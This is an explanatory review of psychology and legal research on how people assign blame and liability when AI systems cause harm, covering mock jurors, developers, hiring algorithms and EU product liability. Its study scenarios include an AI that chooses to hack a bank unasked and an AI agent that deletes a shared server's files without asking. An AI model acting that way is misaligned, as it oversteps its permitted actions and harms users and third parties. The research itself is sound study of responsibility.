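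*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) tests this more directly. In the study, 602 people read about a bank employee who processed loans with either an AI system or a colleague. Participants then divided responsibility for an error the team made between the two teammates, on a scale from 0 to 100. The employee received 11 to 14 points more when the teammate was an AI. Whether the team had falsified clients' finances or only mixed up file numbers made no reliable difference.

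People also saw a bigger gap in autonomy between the employee and an AI than between the employee and a colleague, and this difference accounted for a little under half of the extra responsibility. In a further study with 601 people, how much of a mind participants saw in the AI did not explain the effect. Nyilasy and colleagues conclude that the effect comes from the AI's limited role at work rather than its limited mind. But participants rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, so some may have adjusted their autonomy ratings to fit.

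When 302 people imagined being the employee, they assigned themselves more responsibility when working with an AI (47.8) than with a colleague (40.8), even though they could have protected themselves by blaming the AI. The difference was small (d = 0.24).

Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues, in *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*, found that observers blame a human more for an AI's mistake if the human could have taken over.

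These findings don't show that people generally blame machines less than humans. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021), 198 people read stories about driving mistakes that led to crashes, and they blamed machine drivers more than human drivers for the same mistakes. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) found no difference. In its three studies, with 628 people, a human and a machine each acted independently in settings such as driving, medicine and war. People blamed whichever had broken a norm, and breaking a norm affected blame equally for both.

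An AI that orders Henry to hack the bank gets less blame than a human who gives the same order. Working for someone therefore doesn't fully explain why AIs get less blame, though it fits the loan team and the AI that hacks on Henry's orders. The kind of wrong may matter more. Car crashes usually result from drivers' mistakes, which people may expect a machine to make less often, whereas robbing a bank is a choice, and people may find it easier to believe that a human really made one.

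### Adding the developer

Carro and Lagnado's fourth experiment, again with 160 people, added the AI's developer to the story. When Henry ordered the hacking, the developer had learned from its tests that the system could suggest attacks on banks, but had released it anyway to get ahead of competitors. When Henry asked only for money, the developer had not tested the system properly. Henry also left the AI unsupervised while he went grocery shopping, although the developer expected users to watch it.

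| Average blame, 0 to 100 | User | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the hacking | 86.7 | 47.4 | not mentioned |
| User orders it, developer ignored its tests | 87.5 | 49.2 | 77.8 |
| AI chooses to hack | 49.7 | 73.7 | not mentioned |
| AI chooses to hack, developer tested too little | 36.4 | 68.5 | 82.2 |

When the AI chose to hack, people blamed the developer more than they blamed the AI. The developer received about as much blame for testing too little as for ignoring the test results, even though participants thought a developer that had run the tests was much better able to foresee the crime (80.8 versus 61.7). If the result holds elsewhere, a company can't expect the public to excuse it for not knowing about a danger it never looked for.

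Henry's blame fell by 13 points when the story included a careless developer, even though Henry had now neglected to supervise the AI. The AI's blame fell by only 5 points, which could easily be chance. Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding a human to the chain of events changes only how people judge the other humans. Their evidence is thin, because the drop for Henry was only just reliable and they found no reliable difference between the developer's effect on Henry's blame and on the AI's.

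If the difference is real, the answers to another question may explain it. Participants rated how likely the losses would have been without each party. When the story included the careless developer, they put the chance of losses without Henry at 57 out of 100, compared with 41 when it didn't mention a developer. A system that robs banks when asked for money will eventually get such a request from somebody, so it matters less that Henry made it. Participants put the chance of losses without the AI at about 19 in both versions.

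When Henry had ordered the hacking and the developer had ignored its tests, participants also thought the losses were more likely to have happened without Henry, but they didn't blame him any less. Similarly, the fact that someone else might have ordered a robbery does little to excuse the person who did.

The fifth experiment casts more doubt on the idea that only another human can reduce the user's blame. It left out the developer and described the AI as two components, a language model that turned Henry's request into a plan and an "agentic tool" that broke into the accounts. When Henry asked only for money, his blame fell to 28.2, although the story included no other human to blame. The language model received 69.9 and the tool 79.2, which averages to about the same as the undivided AI. Describing more steps between Henry's request and the crime may have made him seem further from it.

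The tool's higher rating is hard to explain by autonomy, because the language model made the plan and directed the tool. Carro and Lagnado point out that the tool was closer to the outcome. The story also describes the tool as acting "autonomously", which may have added to its blame.

Experiments using a hospital scenario support part of this picture. In *In the loop, out of sync* (2026), 780 people read about an AI system that wrongly gave low priority to a patient, who then died. A nurse operated the system, the hospital's IT staff had designed it and the board had commissioned it. In some versions, the hospital had met two conditions for human control: the system responded to the reasons people would consider decisive, and someone involved understood its abilities and limits. When the hospital had not met these conditions, participants blamed the IT staff and the board more, but their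 judgements of the AI and the nurse did not change. The nurse, unlike Henry, had a professional duty to the patient, which may be why participants did not blame the nurse less when the designers had failed.

In the same experiments, people held the AI about equally responsible whether the nurse had to approve its decisions, could step in when necessary or had no part in them. So lack of supervision alone does not seem to make people blame an AI more. In the bank story, people blamed the AI more when it chose to commit a crime that nobody had asked for.

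### Whether blaming the AI lets people off

Philosophers say there is a "responsibility gap" when no human can fairly be held responsible for a harm, for example because nobody could have predicted what a learning system would do. Carro and Lagnado say their results conflict with this idea, since participants still blamed the user and the developer when the AI had chosen the crime. But a survey of whom people blame can't establish who deserves blame, which is what the philosophical claim is about.

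Their point has support as a description of public opinion. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* reports an experiment in the United States, Japan and Germany in which people held a human-robot team about as responsible for a military harm as a team of two humans.

People may still divide blame differently within such a team. In one of Meier and colleagues' studies, the more people blamed either the human or the machine, the less they blamed the other. Dawtry and Callan found little sign of this trade-off in the story of the military raid. People who blamed the robot more blamed the commanding officer slightly less (a correlation of −0.16), but they blamed the operator just as much. The studies differ in whether the human shares the task or supervises it, and a supervisor can be at fault for what the machine did wrong. These ratings don't determine who pays, which becomes a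 practical problem when a court cannot hold an AI at fault.

The bank experiments all used the same story about one crime, with participants recruited online from Britain and the United States. The loss was financial, so the ratings may not apply to an injury or a death. Blame is only one possible reaction to a system's autonomy, which might also make the system seem threatening before it has done anything wrong.

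Participants also learned from the story exactly who had decided what. After a real theft, the user and the developer would dispute this first. The user would have reason to say he had only asked for money, and the developer would have reason to say the user had ordered the crime.

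## Mock jurors who blame the AI: who pays instead?

The people who blamed an AI for robbing a bank did not have to decide who should repay the customers, but a court would. In American tort law, which lets victims claim compensation for wrongs such as negligence, only a legal person, such as a human being or a corporation, can be a defendant, be at fault or pay. AI systems are not legal persons, so jurors who think an AI was at fault must assign its share to someone else, such as the company behind it, the person who used it or the victim. Real verdicts can't show where that share goes, because the AI is never a party. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (November 2026) had 199 Americans act as mock jurors and divide the fault twice, first with the AI included and then without it.

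### Four accidents with an AI involved

Nguyen and colleagues asked each juror to judge two of four stories, giving one verdict per story. In every story, a victim loses $100,000 and sues both the user of an AI system called GenAIZ and the company that developed and deployed it. Neither the user nor the company meant any harm.

| Story | What happens | Verdicts that gave the AI some fault |
|---|---|---|
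| Fake kidnapping | A fan clones an influencer's voice with GenAIZ and other tools and posts the recordings. A scammer uses one to get money out of her husband. | 15.6% |
| Weight-loss plan | A man passes on a diet from GenAIZ, with its warning to kidney patients, and adds his own advice to fast. His friend ignores the warning, and the fasting damages his kidneys. | 9.5% |
| Leaked manuscript | An editor uploads an author's unpublished novel to GenAIZ for feedback. GenAIZ later reproduces excerpts for strangers, and the publisher cancels the book deal. | 39.6% |
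| Data loss | A restaurant owner asks GenAIZ to fix his website. Without asking, it deletes files from a server he shares with a shop. | 37.1% |

Before they started, the jurors learned a simplified legal definition of fault, which doesn't require malice or even an intention. A party is at fault if a careful party would have acted differently, if doing so would probably have prevented the harm, and if that kind of harm was foreseeable. A surgeon who operates with unwashed hands and infects a patient meets all three conditions.

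About 36 per cent of the jurors gave the AI some fault in at least one story, mainly in the two where the company's product helped cause the loss. In the kidnapping story, by contrast, nobody could show that GenAIZ had made the recording the scammer used, and in the weight-loss story, a doctor testified that the diet itself was safe.

The jurors' written reasons mostly resemble those of the observer who called the painkiller chatbot careless. One gave GenAIZ 65 per cent of the fault for the lost files because it had deleted them "without checking with anyone first", and gave the company none. Another gave it 35 per cent but added that it could delete files only if the company's settings allowed it to. Both assigned a substantial share of the fault to the AI, which cannot pay. The first juror treated it almost as an independent contractor, and the second as an extension of the company.

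### Where the AI's share goes

In the second round, the jurors learned that the AI was not a legal person and could not be at fault. They then divided the 100 per cent again among the victim, the company and the user. Nguyen and colleagues use "blame leakage" to mean any part of the AI's share that goes to the victim or the user instead of the company that deployed the AI.

For example, three jurors (P167, P099 and P033) gave identical verdicts on the leaked manuscript, putting 10 per cent of the fault on the author, 40 on the company, 35 on the editor and 15 on the AI. There are two natural ways to reassign the AI's 15 per cent.

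Under the absolute reference, all of it goes to the company, which then has 55 per cent, while the author stays at 10 and the editor at 35. P167 chose exactly this division.

The proportional reference keeps the three remaining parties' shares in the same ratio. If the AI had a share of *a* per cent and another party had *s* per cent, that party's new share is 100*s* / (100 − *a*). Here, dividing each share by 0.85 gives the author 11.8 per cent, the company 47.1 and the editor 41.2. P099 entered 12, 47 and 41, and explained that "the people and company involved should share that responsibility". In this verdict, 8 points of blame leaked relative to the absolute reference, 2 to the author and 6 to the editor, but none leaked relative to the proportional reference.

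P033 gave the author 25 per cent of the fault, the company 30 and the editor 45. By either measure, blame shifted away from the company. Its share was smaller than before the AI was excluded, while the share of the author, who had only emailed his novel to some friends, more than doubled.

Of the 97 verdicts that gave the AI some fault, 71 (73 per cent) showed leakage against the absolute reference. In 31 of these the blame leaked only to the user, in 23 only to the victim, and in 17 to both. Against the proportional reference, leakage occurred in 26 of 95 verdicts (27 per cent). The other two verdicts are excluded because they gave the AI all the fault, which left no ratio to preserve.

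The higher figure depends on the view that a company should answer for everything its AI does, which Nguyen and colleagues do not fully endorse. A juror who thinks the company did nothing wrong has a reason to put the AI's share elsewhere. The lower figure is better evidence that some jurors favour the company, but it does not show that jurors generally do. In the 26 verdicts without absolute leakage, the company took on all or nearly all of the AI's share, usually more than a proportional split would give it. One of these jurors wrote that if a machine can't be held accountable, its creator "should bear the burden".

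The experiment also had no control group that divided the fault a second time with the AI still included, so we can't rule out that some jurors had changed their minds about the user or the victim. Nguyen and colleagues ignored changes of up to one percentage point or a tenth of the AI's share, whichever was larger, which allows for rounding but not for jurors reconsidering their answers.

### What a victim can lose

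A few percentage points of fault can cost a victim a lot of money. Under Nguyen and colleagues' baseline rules, a court reduces the compensation by the victim's share of the fault, and each defendant pays only for its own share. The table applies these rules to the author's $100,000 loss.

| Juror | Fault of author, company and editor | Author is owed | Author receives if the editor has no money |
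|---|---|---|---|
| P167 | 10%, 55%, 35% | $90,000 | $55,000 |
| P099 | 12%, 47%, 41% | $88,000 | $47,000 |
| P033 | 25%, 30%, 45% | $75,000 | $30,000 |

All three jurors began with the same opinion of what had happened, but the author could receive $25,000 less under P033's decision than under P167's if the editor can't pay. Shifting blame to the victim always reduces the compensation, while shifting it to the user reduces it only when the user can't pay, which is more likely for a private person than for an AI company.

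Jurors may also be more willing to find fault with victims than one would expect. Nguyen and colleagues cite research by Valerie Hans, who found that jurors held corporations to a higher standard than individuals but were also more suspicious of injured people. Jurors are asked who is at fault and by how much, with no mention of payment. Lima and colleagues instead asked people directly who should pay for harm caused by machines. Respondents held both developers and users responsible but expected developers to pay more.

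Some American rules make small changes in fault matter far more. Under contributory negligence, a victim with even 1 per cent of the fault gets nothing, and in other states the cutoff is about half. In a third round, some jurors learned a rule with such a threshold and watched a calculator convert their percentages into dollars. Only 10 of their 258 verdicts crossed the threshold, compared with 3 of 131 among jurors who had learned rules without one. Together, the threshold rules made a verdict favourable to the victim about 4 percentage points more likely, an effect that was only just reliable. Jurors who crossed a threshold gave new arguments about the facts or no explanation, and none mentioned the money. One lowered the victim's fault from 50 to 49 per cent, just enough for the victim to be paid, and otherwise repeated the same reasoning.

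### Does a human-like AI shield the company?

The jury study examined what happens after people blame the AI. In *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (2024), the social psychologist Minjoo Joo studied whether people blame an AI more when they see a mind in it, and whether they then blame the people behind it less. Joo calls the second effect moral scapegoating.

In the first of three studies, 180 people each read three stories based on real incidents. In one, photo software labels a user's African American friends as gorillas, and in another, an AI gives people of high social status priority for COVID-19 vaccines. Participants divided responsibility among four parties, on average giving about 8 per cent to the AI, 40 to the programmer, 35 to the company and 17 to the government. People who saw more agency or experience in the AI gave it a larger share (correlations of 0.36 and 0.39) and gave the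 company a smaller one (−0.19 and −0.23).

Joo then varied how human the AI seemed. Some of the 163 participants in the second study read about an AI called Tay, described as a tall 30-year-old man who liked hiking, had a dog and loved Star Wars. Others read about the same misconduct by an unnamed AI. Those who read about Tay found the AI more at fault (3.03 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 2.36). They did not find the company less at fault; its rating was slightly higher (6.04 compared with 5.63), though this difference was not reliable.

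The third study, with 101 people, was about an AI that showed violent videos to a three-year-old. The human-like version was called Tony, played the guitar and could "make intentional decisions". Participants again divided 100 per cent, this time among five parties.

| Average share of responsibility | Tony | Unnamed AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 10.2% | 5.8% |
| Team managing the AI | 30.1% | 31.0% |
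| Programmer | 25.4% | 22.5% |
| Company | 23.2% | 29.5% |
| Government | 11.1% | 11.2% |

The evidence for this apparent scapegoating is thin. Joo used one-tailed tests, which count a difference only in the expected direction and so make it easier to call a result reliable. The company's drop barely passed (p = 0.045) and would have failed the usual two-tailed test. Joo also had not predicted which human party would benefit, so any of four parties could have produced a positive result. The AI's increase was just as close to the threshold, but the claim that human-like descriptions raise blame for the AI is stronger because the second study also supports it.

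The way participants answered probably matters too. More blame for the AI left less for everyone else when participants had to divide a fixed total, but the company's blame did not fall when they rated each party separately. That gives psychologists reason to suspect that the scapegoating comes from the questionnaire. But juries that apportion fault also divide a fixed total, so in this respect that task is closer to a courtroom than separate ratings are. The important difference is that Joo's participants could leave blame with the AI, whereas a court has to move it to someone else.

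### Why the jurors' views of AI hardly mattered

After giving their verdicts, the jurors in the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues rated AI systems from 0 to 100 on agency (planning and self-control) and experience (pain and pleasure). If seeing a mind in AI leads people to blame it, jurors who gave higher ratings should have assigned GenAIZ more of the fault. The correlation was only 0.12 for agency and 0.11 for experience. Neither differed reliably from zero, and the margins of error rule out correlations above about 0.26.

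The most likely reason is that the questions were about different machines. The jurors rated the AI systems they used in their own lives, such as ChatGPT or Claude, while Joo's participants rated the AI in the story. A juror can doubt that ChatGPT makes plans and still accept that GenAIZ decided to delete the shop's files, because the story describes the decision. Older experiments also link blame to how a particular machine looks or behaves. According to *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* (2023), one team found that people blamed a human-like robot more than a machine-like one for a failed task. Another found that people gave more blame and more credit to a robot that acted on its own, even when its independent behaviour had contributed nothing to the task.

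The ratings were also crude. Two-thirds of the jurors gave AI systems zero for both pain and pleasure, which left little variation to correlate with anything else. Answers to the two agency questions did not agree closely either (a reliability of 0.60, where 1 would be perfect). Such noise weakens a correlation, but correcting for it would raise the agency correlation only from 0.12 to about 0.15, far below Joo's 0.36.

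The legal training may also have mattered. Joo asked about responsibility for a moral violation, which invites people to consider what sort of being the AI is. The jurors had just learned to ask whether a careful party would have acted that way, a question they could answer by looking at what GenAIZ did. Joo also collected the data in January and February 2022, before ChatGPT existed. By 2026, people who had used AI for years may have found it easy to call its conduct careless without thinking it had a mind.

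These explanations are compatible, and the two studies can't separate them. A new study could have jurors rate GenAIZ itself, with half of them reading a version in which it has a name and hobbies. If the mismatch between machines is the main reason, the correlation in that study should be close to Joo's.

### When the nearest human takes the blame

People can blame the wrong person even when nobody blames the machine. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people hold a human operator responsible for the failure of an automated system that the operator barely controlled. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the operator takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the people who designed and managed it.

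One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve had jammed open and cooling water was draining away, but the operators believed there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. They had no direct reading of the water level in the steam generators and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. The plant's managers had known for weeks about problems with a clogged pipe but had kept the reactor running. Newspapers still blamed the accident on human error. Elish thinks the safety driver of the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 could be blamed in the same way. The driver, whose job was to watch the system and step in, faced possible manslaughter charges.

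Elish chose well-known accidents to explain an idea, so those cases can't show how often it happens. The jury experiment gives a rough count for one situation. In 16 of the 95 verdicts, the user received more of the AI's share than a proportional split would have assigned. But not every user in these stories is a crumple zone. The editor chose to upload a novel that belonged to someone else, so he had real control over the leak. The restaurant owner fits better, because he asked for a faster website and had no chance to stop the deletion, though he could have mentioned the shop's files. In 13 verdicts the extra blame went to the victim, who is not an operator.

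### Treating the AI as an employee or a product

American law already makes an employer liable for an employee's whole share of the fault when the employee injures someone through careless work. Nguyen and colleagues describe a Pennsylvania case, *Spencer v. Johnson*, in which a jury put 19 per cent of the fault on an employee and 45 per cent on the employer. The court added the two, and the total of 64 per cent put the employer over the state's 60 per cent threshold, which made it liable for the other defendants' shares too.

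If courts treated an AI in the same way, jurors could say that it was at fault and the company would have to pay the AI's share, with no second round in which some of the blame could shift elsewhere. Companies would also gain nothing in court by replacing a worker with software and then pointing to the software's autonomy. But it is hard to decide who the employer is. GenAIZ was working on the restaurant's website at the owner's request, so the owner looks at least as much like its employer as the company that made it. If the rule applied to him, he would have to pay the AI's share even though he was only its user.

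The other option is to treat the AI as a product. Manufacturers of some products are strictly liable for defects, meaning that a victim need not prove carelessness. In 1944 the California judge Roger Traynor gave the classic justification, that a manufacturer can insure against injuries and spread the cost among its customers. No American state has adopted strict liability for AI products. A narrower Colorado law, which takes effect in January 2027, covers discrimination cases involving automated decisions and divides fault between developers and deployers according to how much each was to blame.

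Nguyen and colleagues instead propose that if both the deployer and the user of a generative AI system were careless, the victim should be able to collect the full compensation from either of them, a rule known as joint and several liability. In the manuscript case, the author would receive everything in the "owed" column of the table even if the editor had no money. Nevada and Oregon keep a similar rule for toxic spills, although they otherwise make defendants pay only their own shares.

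One objection is that jurors might invent a little fault for a wealthy company so that the victim gets paid. The third round of the experiment suggests that few would, at least when they judge alone and on paper. The proposal also wouldn't help in the 24 per cent of AI-blaming verdicts in which blame shifted only to the victim. And a small company that was 1 per cent at fault could have to pay for nearly everything, a drawback that Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge but think worth accepting.

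### The European rules from December 2026

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces a 1985 law on defective products, makes clear that software, including AI systems, is a product even when it runs in the cloud. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The old law still covers earlier products. Member states must pass their own laws by 9 December 2026, and some are late. Five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

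A victim will have to prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused it, but not that the company was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link once the victim has shown that it is likely.

A company can't excuse itself by saying the AI acted unexpectedly, because the directive's preamble makes the manufacturer responsible for a product designed with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour. But it can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. It isn't yet clear how courts will apply that defence to systems whose behaviour surprises even their developers.

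Under the text adopted by the Council of the European Union, a manufacturer's liability does not shrink when a third party, such as a careless user, also contributed to the damage. It can shrink if the victim was at fault, so blaming the victim could still reduce the victim's compensation. A company that sells another firm's product under its own name counts as a manufacturer. When several companies are liable, the victim can claim the whole amount from any of them.

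However, the directive compensates only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that is not purely for business use, and the loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial losses. Probably none of the four victims in the jury experiment could claim from the company under these rules. The husband lost money to a scammer, the author lost a book deal, and the shop owner lost business data. The man with damaged kidneys was injured, but the diet from GenAIZ did not cause the injury. They could still sue under other national laws, but most of these would require them to show that someone was at fault. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that the same gap affects AI agents that handle money, and gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses its agent causes.

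The woman whose kidneys got worse after a chatbot recommended a painkiller would have a better case, since she suffered a physical injury. But under the directive, information such as an e-book is not a product. The company could argue that its chatbot only gave her information, and she could reply that unsafe software produced it. Her claim may depend on which argument a court accepts.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate law on AI liability that might have filled some of these gaps, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new one in October 2026, while a leading centre-right member replied that the EU's AI Act was enough. In the United States, senators from both parties want makers and users of advanced AI to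 face civil and criminal liability for its misuse, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

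## A hiring algorithm that discriminates: what happens when no malice is seen

The mock jurors could find an AI at fault without thinking it meant any harm, because the legal definition they had learned was only about care. Outside a courtroom, people's anger at a wrong depends partly on why they think someone did it. A manager who rejects a well-qualified woman may have misread her application or may dislike women, and the second explanation makes the rejection look much worse. If a program rejects her, she loses the same job, but people may doubt that the program dislikes anyone.

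Amazon once developed a program that rated job applicants. It marked down résumés that contained phrases such as "women's chess club captain" or the names of women's colleges. Amazon scrapped the program and said it had never used it. Bigman, Wilson and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, modeled eight studies on this case, with almost 4,000 participants, most of them in North America. They predicted an "algorithmic outrage deficit", in which people would be less outraged by discrimination when it came from an algorithm.

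### Less anger at the same discrimination

In the basic story, a software company called AeonTech hires almost no women, although many apply. An audit traces the problem to the first stage of selection, where every applicant gets between one and five stars. In one version, a self-learning algorithm called SigmaEvalu8 assigns the stars, and in the other, a human resources specialist does. Both systematically give women fewer stars than men.

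In the first study, 230 people rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed that the algorithm or the specialist was sexist, was prejudiced, disliked women and did not want to hire them for skilled jobs. Agreement averaged 54 for the algorithm and 72 for the specialist (d = 0.69). In the second study, 770 people also rated their anger, outrage and disgust at the discrimination. These averaged 61 for the algorithm and 73 for the specialist (d = 0.42).

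Five more experiments, some about race or age, found a gap in the same direction. It ranged from d = 0.80 in a study of 122 people to d = 0.26 in the largest study, a British sample of 1,503. In two of the eight main studies, the gap was not reliable at first, and the researchers recruited more people until it was. That makes false positives more likely, but they had registered the extra recruitment in advance, and the results held up under a stricter test. The gap is probably real in these scenarios, but its size is closer to small than to medium.

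It may not hold in others. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reported four studies with 1,252 people. Participants thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a human who discriminated in the same way. Bigman worked on both projects, so rivalry between laboratories does not explain the conflicting results.

An average of 54 also means that participants did not, on the whole, deny that the algorithm was prejudiced. People in other surveys attribute almost no feelings to software, so participants probably did not think SigmaEvalu8 literally disliked women. Some may have called it "sexist" or "prejudiced" because its ratings were skewed, without attributing a motive to it.

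Bigman and colleagues do not call the lower outrage irrational. Someone who is less angry because they think a program has no ill will towards women is not necessarily making a mistake. But when people in the first study were asked whether the algorithm or the specialist had discriminated and had treated men and women differently, they agreed less about the algorithm (80, against 89), although both had given women lower ratings. This result is harder to defend, and it suggests that the wrong itself can seem slightly smaller when people see no motive.

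### Whether perceived prejudice explains the gap

In the second study, people who saw less prejudice were less outraged, and this accounted statistically for the whole 12-point gap. Perceived intention accounted for part of the gap. The link between perceived prejudice and outrage may look stronger than it is, because participants answered the questions about prejudice just before the ones about outrage.

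A later study with 783 people tested the explanation more directly by giving participants different information about the programmers. Some read that the algorithm came from a company known for hostility to women, where 95 per cent of the programmers were men. Others read that women had founded the company and that it employed and paid both sexes equally.

| Average rating, 1 to 7 | Perceived prejudice | Outrage |
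|---|---|---|
| Human specialist | 5.10 | 5.85 |
| Algorithm from a sexist company | 5.05 | 5.83 |
| Algorithm, makers not mentioned | 4.20 | 5.52 |
| Algorithm from an egalitarian company | 3.79 | 4.96 |

The gap between algorithm and human disappeared when the algorithm's makers were sexist and more than doubled when they were egalitarian, even though women had lost the same jobs in both cases. Bigman and colleagues admit that participants may simply have applied their opinion of the software company to everything connected with it.

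They therefore ran another study, with 737 people, that didn't mention the algorithm's makers. One description compared the algorithm to a human on a hiring committee, with its own tastes and opinions, and the other called it a tool that performs calculations. People saw the human-like algorithm as more prejudiced (60 versus 46) but were no more outraged by it (52 in both cases). This 14-point difference in perceived prejudice was almost as large as the one between the algorithm and the human in the second study, where perceived prejudice seemed to explain a 12-point gap in outrage.

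Bigman and colleagues suggest that a human-like description also makes people more trusting and forgiving, which cancels out the first effect. *When algorithmic managers fail to fulfill their promises* (2026) offers some support. Employees in its experiments found an algorithmic manager that broke certain promises about their work especially unfair if it lacked human-like traits. But the statistical case for a second effect has the same arithmetical weakness as the one in the experiments on George, the robot stabbed with a scalpel.

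Another explanation that fits both studies is that prejudice may make people angry mainly when they can trace it to a person. They can do this with a sexist specialist or a sexist programmer, but the human-like algorithm's preferences were not attributed to any person.

Among 155 employees of Norwegian technology companies, those who said they knew more about AI showed a larger difference between their outrage at an algorithm and at a human. This may be because they were quicker to think of skewed training data, but the study did not test this.

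### Judging people by intentions and machines by outcomes

*How Humans Judge Machines* (Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments with 5,904 Americans on many wrongs, including discrimination. Some participants judged a human, and others judged a machine that did the same thing. Overall, the book concludes that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes.

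In one scenario, a tsunami is approaching a town of 10,000 people. The decision-maker, either a politician or an algorithm, can save half of them for certain or try to evacuate everyone with a 50 per cent chance of success. On average, either choice saves 5,000 people. Separate groups of participants read that the decision-maker took the safe option, took the risk and succeeded, or took the risk and failed, and many people died.

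When the decision-maker took the safe option, participants judged the politician and the algorithm to be about equally moral. When the gamble failed, they judged the politician's decision more morally right and the algorithm's more harmful. Hidalgo and colleagues suggest that the politician got credit for trying to save everyone, while the algorithm seemed defective. A general dislike of algorithms can't easily explain the result, because the two were rated so similarly after the safe choice. But participants rated the two failed gambles as equally intentional, so if they excused the politician for having a good motive, their ratings of intention didn't reflect it.

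To look for a pattern across their scenarios, the researchers fitted an equation to more than 27,000 responses. It predicts how wrong an act seems from how harmful and how intentional it seems, with all three on a scale from 0 to 1. Leaving out a constant, it is:

wrongness = *a* × harm + *b* × intention + *c* × harm × intention

| | *a* | *b* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | 0.345 | −0.168 | 0.303 |
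| Humans | 0.182 | −0.163 | 0.513 |

People excuse accidents by humans more readily than accidents by machines. When an act seems wholly unintentional, going from no harm to the greatest harm adds 0.35 to its wrongness for a machine and only 0.18 for a human. Intention matters for both, but considerably more for humans. When an act causes the greatest harm, going from no intention to full intention adds 0.35 for a human (*b* + *c*) and 0.14 for a machine.

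The equation accounts for less than half of the variation in the answers. It uses harm and intention to predict wrongness, although all three ratings depend on whether participants read about a human or a machine. Hidalgo and colleagues call this a "heroic assumption". Participants who already think an act is wrong may also rate it as more harmful for that reason.

The book also includes hiring scenarios in which a new manager or algorithm never selects Hispanic, African American or Asian candidates, even when they are equally qualified. Participants saw the human as more intentional and more responsible, but there was little difference in how wrong they thought the action was. This is compatible with the outrage deficit, because people can be less angry at a program and still think that what happened was almost as wrong.

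### What the company gains

Blaming an algorithm would help a company only if it made people less outraged at the company as well as at the discrimination. Bigman and colleagues tested this by measuring 458 people's outrage at AeonTech before and after they learned of the discrimination. Outrage at the company started at 24 when an algorithm screened applicants and 11 when a specialist did. The news then raised it by 41 points for the algorithm and 49 for the specialist. Bigman and colleagues emphasise the smaller rise, but using an algorithm did not help AeonTech, because outrage ended at 65 for the algorithm and 60 for the specialist, with no reliable difference between them.

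When another 211 people compared two companies side by side, they did judge a discriminating company slightly less harshly if it had used an algorithm (54 versus 60). They also gave a company less credit for hiring many women if an algorithm was responsible. The Norwegian employees were less outraged by the algorithm but about as likely to want a public apology, an internal audit and an effort to hire more women.

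The company benefited most on the question of legal liability. In the last study, 225 men read that rejected applicants were suing AeonTech for intentional discrimination. Their support for holding the company liable averaged 49 when the algorithm had rated the women and 67 otherwise (d = 0.61), and lower perceived prejudice explained most of the difference. However, they had just read that such a claim requires proof of intentional prejudice. Under that rule, a careful juror should want more evidence before finding a company liable for what a self-learning program did.

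American law does not always require proof of intent. Hidalgo and colleagues cite *Griggs v. Duke Power Company*, a 1971 case in which the Supreme Court ruled that an employer's practices can be unlawful because of their discriminatory outcomes, whatever the intent. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) points out that most real cases of algorithmic discrimination would not count as "disparate treatment", the American category that requires intent. European law on direct discrimination instead examines the reasons or grounds for a decision, so it could cover many of these cases.

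### Wrongs that people overlook

The people who judged AeonTech learned from an audit that discrimination had taken place. In practice, somebody has to notice discrimination before anyone can judge it. In *Michael is better than Mehmet*, Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024) gave 260 people an algorithm's recommendations about job applicants. Of those whose recommendations were biased, about 60 per cent did not notice the bias.

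The rejected applicants may not complain either. *For Me or Against Me?* found that people thought an unfavourable decision about themselves was fairer, and reacted less negatively to it, when it came from an AI rather than a human. Those decisions weren't necessarily discriminatory, but an applicant who sees only her own rejection usually can't tell whether hers was.

Even when a case has been publicised, people can be unsure whether a moral violation occurred. Shank and DeSanti (2018), in *Attributions of Morality and Mind to Artificial Intelligence after Real-World Moral Violations*, used seven real events from the news, including a beauty contest in which an AI judge chose mostly light-skinned winners. They varied whether the account included the violation and whether it explained the AI's algorithm. Among people who read about a violation, 43.5 per cent said they were sure that one had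 occurred. Some of the others may have had only slight doubts.

People were more likely to report a violation when they had read about the algorithm. Explaining how a program reached its result may rule out innocent reasons for it, such as the judge merely preferring certain contestants. This does not contradict the Norwegian finding, because knowing a lot about AI in general is different from knowing what went wrong in a particular case.

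The violation made people see the AI as more in the wrong, but not the organisation, the programmer or the users. People also attributed moderate awareness and intention to the AI. Explaining the algorithm slightly increased how much mind they saw in it, though this effect was only marginal. People who saw more mind in the AI thought its conduct was more intentional and more wrong. An explanation that helps people recognise a wrong could therefore also lead them to blame the software for it.

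### Motive in the machine or in its makers

These findings suggest a dilemma for anyone who wants to hold a company responsible for a discriminatory program. If people attribute a motive to the program, they may blame the company less, but if they see no motive, they may be less angry and less inclined to act. Bigman and colleagues worry that discrimination could then "go unnoticed and unopposed".

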